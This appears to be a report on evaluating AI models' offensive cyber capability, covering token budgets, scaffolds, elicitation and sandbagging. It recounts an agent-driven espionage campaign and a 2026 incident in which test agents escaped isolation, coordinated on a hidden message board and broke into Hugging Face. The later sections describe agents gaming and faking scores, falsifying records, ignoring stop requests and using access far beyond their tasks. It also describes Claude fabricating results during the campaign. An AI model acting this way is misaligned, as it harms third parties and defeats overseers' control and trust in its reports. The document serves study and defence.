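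A simpler option is to choose one budget in advance and state it. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for security work, does this and argues that a Cybench score without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". A fixed, published budget is enough for comparing models under that limit, but not for choosing between them at other budgets. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, the leading agent changed with the budget.

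Full curves are hard to produce mainly because the largest runs are expensive. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI is trying to find the smallest informative budget by checking when the number of tasks a model can solve stops rising. It is also trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones. Such predictions could easily go wrong. On The Last Ones, the completion rate was zero at every budget below 30 million tokens, so those runs would give a forecaster no warning that it would rise at larger budgets. The number of steps completed is more useful for prediction because it can rise long before any model reaches the end.

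## What better tools and human operators add to a model

Better tools can change what an agent achieves with the same token budget, and a human operator can redirect it when it goes wrong. On a live university network in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 earned 53 points in one scaffold and 19 in another. In other tests, however, switching between competent scaffolds made almost no difference.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

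In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten cybersecurity professionals and several AI agents attack the computer science networks of a large research university. Penetration testing means attacking a network, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and the university scanned them for weaknesses every month. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 for at least ten hours of work.

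They also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to helper agents, each with task-specific instructions, and a separate module checks whether the flaws they report are real. ARTEMIS keeps a task list and notes, and regularly summarises its progress and starts a fresh session, so it can work for much longer than most scaffolds. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. Someone watched every agent session and could stop it.

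Each participant's score was the sum over all valid flaws,

*S* = Σ (*Tᵢ* + *Wᵢ*)

where *Tᵢ* measures how hard flaw *i* was to find and exploit, and *Wᵢ* runs from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost some points for difficulty.

| Place | Participant | Valid flaws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
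| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 7–13 | 65.0–90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 4–6 | 39.0–53.0 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 3 | 25.4–26.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would have come second if ranked on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so its high ranking depends little on how the researchers weighted the two.

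The three GPT-5 results give the cleanest comparison of scaffolds. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a simpler scaffold from earlier research. GPT-5 did almost as well in Codex as in ARTEMIS on severity (26 points against 29), but only about half as well on difficulty. Codex and CyAgent mostly reported flaws that a scanning program could find. They also stopped early, Codex in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS was both better organised and more persistent, and the scores do not show how much each advantage contributed.

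The models may not explain the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS, although Lin and colleagues attribute it to them. The better version also used five different models as supervisors, and Claude Sonnet 4, which ran that version's helper agents, did little better than GPT-5 when both used CyAgent.

Three other scaffolds found nothing. One, Incalmo, got stuck while it was still exploring the network. The other two, MAPTA and Anthropic's Claude Code, refused the task, so their results don't measure the models' skill. The same models did the same work in ARTEMIS without refusing.

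Cybench, the public set of capture-the-flag tasks, would not have shown most of this difference. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap of about one task. On the live network, it scored 2.7 times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation but no knowledge of security, and a short task on a single machine needs little planning. A tester who compared the two scaffolds only on Cybench would have had little reason to choose ARTEMIS, even though it did far better on a real network.

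The ranking has weaknesses. The researchers tested a scaffold they had designed, and each agent made only one scored run, so luck may explain some of the gaps. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions its defences would normally have blocked, which probably raised everyone's score. But the participants had only four days of access, while a normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks.

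### What the agents missed, and what they cost

Five of the 11 flaws that ARTEMIS reported with GPT-5 were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports. In one case, ARTEMIS took a web server's "200 OK" reply as proof that it had logged in, when anyone looking at a screen would have seen that the site had sent it back to the login page.

ARTEMIS could not operate a graphical interface, so it missed a serious vulnerability. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, while ARTEMIS reported only minor faults in the same page. Working without a browser helped ARTEMIS on another server, whose encryption was so old that modern browsers would not load its web page. The professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

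To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws, the researchers picked four that people had found and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found every flaw at least once, but needed the most detailed hint to find one in a login page. It could often exploit a flaw it had failed to notice. A skilled operator might supply such a hint in a minute, but would have to guess at flaws the researchers already knew about.

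ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with the mix of models. Lin and colleagues compare these rates with about $60 an hour for an American penetration tester. The comparison favours the agents because it leaves out the time people would spend checking false reports.

### How Project Naptime changed a test's answer

In 2024, researchers had already seen a scaffold overturn a test's conclusion. CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta, gave models the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would make it fail. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning and could not run the program. Meta's researchers concluded that models were still far from doing this task well.

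Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this format was unrealistically hard. Their Project Naptime gave models room to reason, a debugger, a way to run Python code, a tool for browsing source code and an automatic check of each answer. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. On harder memory flaws, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

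Those figures compare a single attempt under the old format with as many as 20 under the new one. Glazunov and Brand also published results with the number of attempts matched. For the harder flaws, the table uses their corrected version of the test, which detects crashes more reliably and removes an unintended easy solution.

| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Original format, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
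|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Harder memory flaws, corrected test | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The scaffold greatly improved the results on buffer overflows. It helped much less on the harder flaws, and most of its benefit there appeared only with repeated attempts.

Weaker models gained less because they struggled to use several tools in a row. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 0.19 to 0.21. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in Naptime, partly because nobody had told it what the task was. Its score rose to 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

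Glazunov and Brand warned that these were tidy exercises and that models were still far from helping much with their daily work. Models can now help much more with that work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. The model solved 19 of 197 challenges and found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in several phones. In one task, it read the target software's public code repository and found a bug fix that the developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. It then worked out how to attack the installed version, which lacked the fix. Irregular reports the success rate of whichever scaffold did best, so a poor one does not lower the result.

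### When a different scaffold makes little difference

Companies that sell coding agents put a lot of work into their scaffolds, so testers who use simpler ones might underestimate the models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two comparisons. With Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. With GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which proposes several possible actions and carries out the one it rates highest.

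Neither commercial product gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them, about what chance would produce, and Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

METR explains this by noting that people usually work alongside these products. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end, found the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR acknowledges that it adapted the two products only roughly and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better, but doubts that the time horizon would more than double. All four scaffolds let the model run commands and see the results, so the comparison does not show how much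 worse a model does without those abilities.

Starace (2026) found a much less uniform pattern in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that writes a plan before acting, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for four of the models.

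| Model | Gap on easier questions (points) | Gap on harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a 10-point gap on the harder questions and a smaller gap than Opus on the easier ones.

A software fault spoiled some of the Claude runs. Excluding those runs narrowed the gap for Opus to 3 points on the easier questions and widened it to 28 on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the reviewer. Opus gained more on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models.

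Planning and review may not account for all of the 28 points, because ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have done some of the planning that the scaffolds supplied.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that switching scaffolds changed a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token cap, the less efficient scaffold would run out much sooner, and the gap in success rates would probably widen.

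### Missing abilities and avoidable failures

A scaffold supplies a missing ability when the model could not do the task without it. A debugger lets a model observe what a program does instead of having to predict it. An agent that cannot see or click on a screen will miss flaws that can be reached only by clicking. Notes and summaries let an agent keep working on a job that would otherwise be too long for it.

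Other features only help the agent use abilities it already has. For example, the sentence that nearly tripled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score contained no technical knowledge. Similarly, a reminder that most of the budget remains can keep an agent from quitting after 20 minutes.

Attackers can fix a model's avoidable failures and build tools for abilities it lacks, so both kinds of help count in an estimate of what attackers could do. How long a low score stays low depends on which kind the model needs. Anyone who reads the logs can spot and fix an avoidable failure, perhaps on the day of release. A missing ability stays missing until someone builds the tool and the model is good enough to use it, which the weaker models in Naptime were not.

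This may also explain why the comparisons disagree. METR's scaffolds all had the essential tools, and many of its tasks have a clear goal that the agent can work towards step by step. The university network had thousands of possible targets and no indication of which were vulnerable, so an agent gained much more from keeping track of its leads. A tester can't assume that a scaffold that works well on one kind of task will work well on another.

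### A real campaign with people in charge

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

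The hackers built a framework around Claude Code that split the work among several copies of Claude and tracked progress for days at a time. It relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people set the direction and made the main decisions.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
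| Breaking in | Mapped systems, found flaws, wrote and tested attack code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected stolen passwords and tested where they worked | Authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Decided what to take |

In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's time mattered because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS had the same problem with false reports a few months later.

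Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one who called it a "marketing stunt" and another who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to look for the same attackers. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said the report gave no evidence for its attribution. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports the researchers' objection that, in their own experience, agents could not complete work with many steps without human help.

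The missing evidence is a serious weakness because outsiders cannot check who the attackers were, how many break-ins succeeded or how Anthropic arrived at 80% to 90%. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so its estimate of the human share may leave out work the hackers did elsewhere. It did give one reason to believe that Claude was working largely alone, since requests arrived at several per second, far faster than a person could type them. Anthropic also admitted that Claude invented results, which makes the report look less like an advertisement.

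Later cases make the general pattern more credible, though they do not verify this one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that state services, criminals and lone individuals now run operations in the same way, and that public software gives anyone who downloads it much of the same scaffolding. A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Microsoft had already published a report on one of the group's methods, which provides some outside confirmation of the Russian case.

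### Did the published tests miss this?

About two weeks after detecting the campaign, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. CyberScoop quotes the model's safety assessment, which found "a critical gap" in its ability to carry out a complete cyber operation mostly by itself and concluded that the gap significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. Yet Anthropic's November report describes an attack that was "largely executed without human intervention" and presumably used older models.

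Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that the older models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 31 and 25 of 48 hacking challenges, respectively. Opus 4 also solved 22 of 39 Cybench tasks, according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. Anthropic reports that the newer Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench tasks with ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9% for a model released in February 2025.

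The two accounts of Claude's abilities are compatible if the tests and the campaign required different things of the model. The tests measured how far a model could get on its own. The hackers needed only a model that was good enough at each step, with people to choose targets and discard false results. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes models that could not yet carry out a full intrusion alone and relied on people for goals, coordination and error correction. GTG-1002's operators and framework provided all three.

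The campaign could also succeed even if most of its attacks failed. Suppose the attackers had a 15% chance of breaking into each of 30 organisations. They would expect to break into four or five, and if the attempts were independent, they would have about a 99% chance of breaking into at least one. An attempt on a single test network with the same 15% chance would usually fail. The assessment could therefore be right about the model's reliability and still give defenders too little warning of what a patient group could do with it.

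The choice of scaffold may also have contributed. The Stack reports that Anthropic tested Opus 4 with Incalmo, the scaffold that later stalled on the university network when Lin and colleagues ran it with GPT-5. That is a good reason to try more than one scaffold, but it does not show that Incalmo limited Claude's performance, because the model and the network were different. Nobody has published a test that would settle the question by running the same Claude model against the same targets with and without skilled operators.

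### When a failure shows inability

How much a failure proves depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it always fails. If a model with the ability would fail with probability *c*, then after one failure

P(capable | failure) = *c* / (1 + *c*)

With a good test, *c* might be 10%, and one failure lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. A poor scaffold might raise *c* to 60%, in which case one failure lowers the probability only to about 38%. Repeating the test does not help if a broken tool caused the failure, because the tool will be broken every time.

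Testers therefore need to know why an agent failed. METR's guidelines on elicitation sort failures into three types:

- Spurious bottlenecks have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
- Real bottlenecks have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea, for instance, or lose track of what it learned earlier.
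- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens.

Testers first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure appears in the final test, they fix it and rerun the task, or count it as a success. They should try to fix real bottlenecks during practice, but any that appear in the final test count as failures. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious failures or real bottlenecks. After the test, they read every run that fell short of the best score and state that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the results.

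Under this scheme, the refusals by Claude Code and MAPTA were spurious, and Codex's early exit probably was too. ARTEMIS's failure to notice certain flaws looks more like a real bottleneck. Its lack of a graphical interface is harder to classify, because that depends on how much work adding one would take. METR describes the categories as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it wrote the guidelines.

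METR bases its risk judgments on more than scores. When it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to pose a low risk, it also used the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's statements about how the company trained it. This makes the conclusion better informed but partly dependent on the developer's word.

Published research often gives readers much less information. *Frontier Lag* examined papers that test language models and found that only 21% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. About half of all the papers' abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although each paper had tested specific models and settings.

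### What fine-tuning can rule out

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, is a stronger way to draw out a model's ability than rewriting its instructions. It can remove refusals and bad habits, and make the model familiar with a tool. If the model still fails after extensive training on similar tasks, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

It is not conclusive, however. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that training on human examples teaches a model to work as people do, which may not suit it. In one test of AI research, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts. A model trained to copy the experts might lose that advantage. Testers can reward good results instead of supplying examples, but this works only if they can recognise a good result and the model sometimes produces one.

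Fine-tuning can also make a model look more capable than it was. If the practice tasks are too similar to the test, the model may learn the ability during training. This is an error if the claim concerns a model that outsiders can use but not retrain, but not if real attackers could train the model in the same way, as they could with an open-weight model. Using less similar practice tasks avoids the problem, but the training may then not fix whatever caused the model to fail the test.

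### A model that does not try

All of this is harder if a model can do the task but deliberately does badly. In the formula above, *c* is then close to 1, and the tester learns almost nothing from a failure, however often they repeat the test.

Training can remove this behaviour if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and is penalised for it. In an example from Redwood Research where the first condition fails, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. A model that underperforms only on one especially important task is never penalised if that task is in the test set. The second condition fails if the people grading the work can't tell when it falls short of the model's best.

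A model that hides its abilities may still do badly on easy questions while answering harder ones correctly, or fall below the trend set by earlier models. These signs are most useful where testers can predict what a model should be able to do, and least useful for new abilities. Redwood Research judged that models at the time of its post could barely reason about hiding their abilities, and probably not reliably. Testers need to recheck that judgement for later models.

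METR suggests that testers try their methods for drawing out hidden abilities on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the instructions contain a particular password. If testers who do not know the password cannot recover the hidden ability, they have little reason to trust their methods on other models that might have hidden abilities. Success is encouraging, but if a model learned to underperform on its own, its abilities might be harder to recover.

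## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they attacked the company mostly to learn how the scoring worked. This was the reverse of a behavior testers worry about, in which models underperform to hide their abilities. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had placed one of the two models involved below its most dangerous category for hacking.

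### The ratings before July

OpenAI has two main danger levels for hacking, High and Critical, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines. A High model removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help
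- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal

On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the company's new flagship model fell below Critical. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not combine them into a complete working attack by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

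Those conditions were fairly generous, so a small token budget doesn't explain the result. According to the system card, Sol had the targets' source code, several days to work and a scaffold that could pursue many leads at once. OpenAI identified judgement as the main obstacle. Sol could search widely, but it was poor at deciding which leads to pursue further and at turning a crash into something an attacker could use.

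Outside testers gave mixed reports. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sol finished The Last Ones, its simulated company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside. Irregular thought Sol was about as good as GPT-5.5 or slightly better, with weaknesses against hardened targets and in organising an operation.

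### Three ways to count a cheating run

METR tested Sol on software tasks, and its estimate of Sol's time horizon varied widely depending on how it scored runs in which Sol broke the rules. Sol did so more often than any other public model METR had tested with its simple ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used trial submissions to uncover the hidden tests. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

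| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 3 of 10 succeed |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 3 of 5 succeed |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | 8 of 10 succeed |

The last column shows how this can happen. An agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30%, 60% or 80%, depending on the rule, so tasks of this length are beyond its 50% time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

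With *s* honest successes, *c* cheating runs and *f* honest failures, the three rates always come in the same order:

*s*/(*s* + *c* + *f*) ≤ *s*/(*s* + *f*) ≤ (*s* + *c*)/(*s* + *c* + *f*)

The range of estimates widens as an agent cheats more. Sol's highest estimate was more than 23 times its lowest, although all three estimates came from the same runs.

A cheating run does not show whether the agent could have done the task honestly. The first rule is accurate only if the agent never could, and the third only if it always could. Leaving the runs out is accurate only if the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, so it overstates the agent's ability if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck.

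The best way to score cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. An employer who needs working software should count it as failure. But someone estimating what a model could do to a computer system shouldn't give it a zero for extracting hidden files, because real attackers do the same and that skill is part of what the tester is trying to measure.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

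### What ExploitGym measures

The July agents were taking a test that also counts rule-breaking as failure. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Chromium's JavaScript engine. The agent receives the flawed software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn these into an attack that runs unauthorized code on a separate target and retrieves a flag. A second AI agent then judges the run and rejects it if the attack relied on a different flaw.

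The judge rejected many attacks that worked:

| Model | Flags captured | Runs accepted | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |

The two models captured nearly the same number of flags, but Mythos Preview had many more accepted runs. In most of the rejected runs the researchers examined, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. In a few, it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for others. Wang and colleagues consider this an important sign of capability. They kept the stricter score because it makes comparisons fairer and helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is. Those are good reasons, but a real attacker would use whichever flaw worked.

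Other test conditions both lowered and raised the scores. Each agent had one attempt and two hours. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. They had also switched off standard protections, which raised the scores. With the protections on, Mythos Preview repeated only 45 of its 157 successes, and GPT-5.5 repeated 21 of its 120.

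Some tasks are also impossible, because the assigned flaw can't lead to a successful attack. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model has ever solved. If 30% were impossible, at least 269 should have remained unsolved. Either the developers' estimate is too high or some of the solutions OpenAI recorded used a flaw other than the assigned one.

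### From a message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally block hacking. The company meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. But the agents needed to install software, and they all did so through the same internal service.

OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when an agent in training could not find a file and left a note on this service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 June, the day OpenAI announced Sol's rating, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

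The new runs involved tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. The main events followed within a week:

- **8 July:** Agents reached a public website through the rebuilt service and found a new way to leave messages on it. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help, which started the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
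- **9 July:** Agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, which gave them freer access to the internet.
- **10 July:** One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- **11 July:** The same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files, including more credentials. Hundreds of agents joined the attack, and by late afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the company's systems.
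- **12 July:** Agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers, less than 13 hours after running their first command. At around 01:30 UTC, many of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut off the agents that remained.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

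Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

Impossible tasks seem to have started most of this. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others. This supports the suspicion that agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, which would mean that METR's middle estimate for Sol is too high.

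A mistake by the agents made matters worse. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the judge to reject a flag obtained this way, so they spent days trying to get around it. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI's July runs did not use the judge, in which case the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

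The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find information about the scoring there. Of 100 sampled agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned this as a reason. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions, which, along with other agents' records, interested 89 of the same 100. Under either explanation, the agents cheated despite the prospect of failing for it, and treated that prospect as a second problem to solve.

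### Two models with unequal roles

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was similar in size to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. Its agents found the credentials, the first way into Hugging Face, and the route to administrator access.

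Sol's agents did less but still broke into Hugging Face. One confirmed that some exposed credentials worked and used them to create a new repository. Another repeated a known attack and ran code on a different server, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to gain wider access. Two more read small amounts of protected data.

Sol's 5% share does not measure how likely it was to join in, because the share also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. The research model had a history of this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that agents had increasingly tampered with systems outside their tasks and shared data without permission. They had sometimes earned rewards for doing so, which reinforced the behaviour.

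### What a score for one agent leaves out

An ExploitGym score measures how often a single agent, starting from scratch, completes a task by the assigned route. The July attack differed from those test conditions in several ways, and cooperation was probably the most important.

Consider an attack with *m* steps, where each agent has a probability *p* of working out any given step. An agent working alone completes the attack with probability *p*^*m*. If *n* agents share everything they learn, only one of them has to solve each step, so the group's chance is

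P(group succeeds) = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*m*

A lone agent with a 5% chance of completing each of four steps succeeds about once in 160,000 attempts. With 100 agents, the chance that at least one finishes is about 1 in 1,600 if they work separately and about 98% if they share their discoveries. Most of the improvement comes from sharing, because without it each agent has to solve all four steps itself.

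The formula overestimates how well real groups perform because it assumes that agents work independently and share perfectly. The July agents duplicated work, accidentally impersonated one another and sometimes ignored requests to stop. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. But their examples mostly come from projects to defeat the scorer, and they could not tell how much the coordination helped overall.

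The break-in itself may have needed less cooperation, since the same agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. Nobody has tested whether one agent running the research model could have completed the attack alone. The investigators could not run the model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

At least one line of work was impossible for a lone agent. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer handles the submission. Some agents near the end of their budgets left behind programs to report this to the board. They risked failing their own tasks to do it, and one report revealed part of the command that ran the scorer. A single agent's score would show only whether that agent passed, even if its report helped hundreds of others.

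Agents also used knowledge from earlier runs. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent became a leading coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator control. Agents can't build on earlier agents' work in this way if a test wipes everything between attempts.

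The agents also used leaked credentials, another organisation's application and a service shared by all the agents. These routes lay outside the assigned tasks, and ExploitGym does not reward them. Pentagon testers face similar limits when they can't attack a contractor's network, even though a hostile state would.

Finally, Hugging Face was a real target, with users who had left credentials in public. Unlike ExploitGym, it also had a security team, and it detected the intrusion and shut the agents out.

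### Who was surprised, and by what

The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone. It cited several independent tests in which leading models had found previously unknown flaws in real software, combined flaws into longer attacks or taken over simulated company networks. Mythos and Sol also scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability. Epoch AI acknowledged that the details would have been hard to predict, and it treated the models' choice to attack as a separate matter.

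The argument's strength is that it relies on tests that existed before the attack. But Epoch AI made it with hindsight, and the earlier assessments were mixed. Irregular, one of the testers Epoch AI cites, had found that Sol was weak at organising an operation, and OpenAI had described Sol as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. Epoch AI also wrote before anyone had published the number of agents involved, so the prediction it defended was about what models could do and did not cover 700 agents cooperating.

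Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was surprised by the lack of human direction. He found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously" (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). His surprise might have been at the agents' skill or at their willingness to act.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later explained what she had got wrong before she saw the evidence. She had expected a few agents that escaped separately, or one agent with several helpers, but found 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. She had assumed that reports of agents leaving notes for each other referred to something minor. She had also thought the agents were trying to steal answers, and had not expected them to sacrifice their own chances to help others. Finally, she was surprised by how hard they worked to falsify records of their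 own actions to fool the scorer. They succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts.

These surprises mostly concern propensity and scale. Cotra did not list the ability to break into a company among them, although she considered what the agents achieved far more serious than earlier public cases. Her account is compatible with Epoch AI's, because a person could know that a model was capable of breaking into Hugging Face and still not expect hundreds of copies to organise themselves and do it.

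Warnings about propensity preceded the intrusion. METR had reported that Sol cheated at a record rate, and OpenAI's system card noted that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The UK institute had also described a model that tried to reach the test's own infrastructure when given an impossible task. OpenAI had even more direct evidence because its agents had been leaving each other messages since May. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

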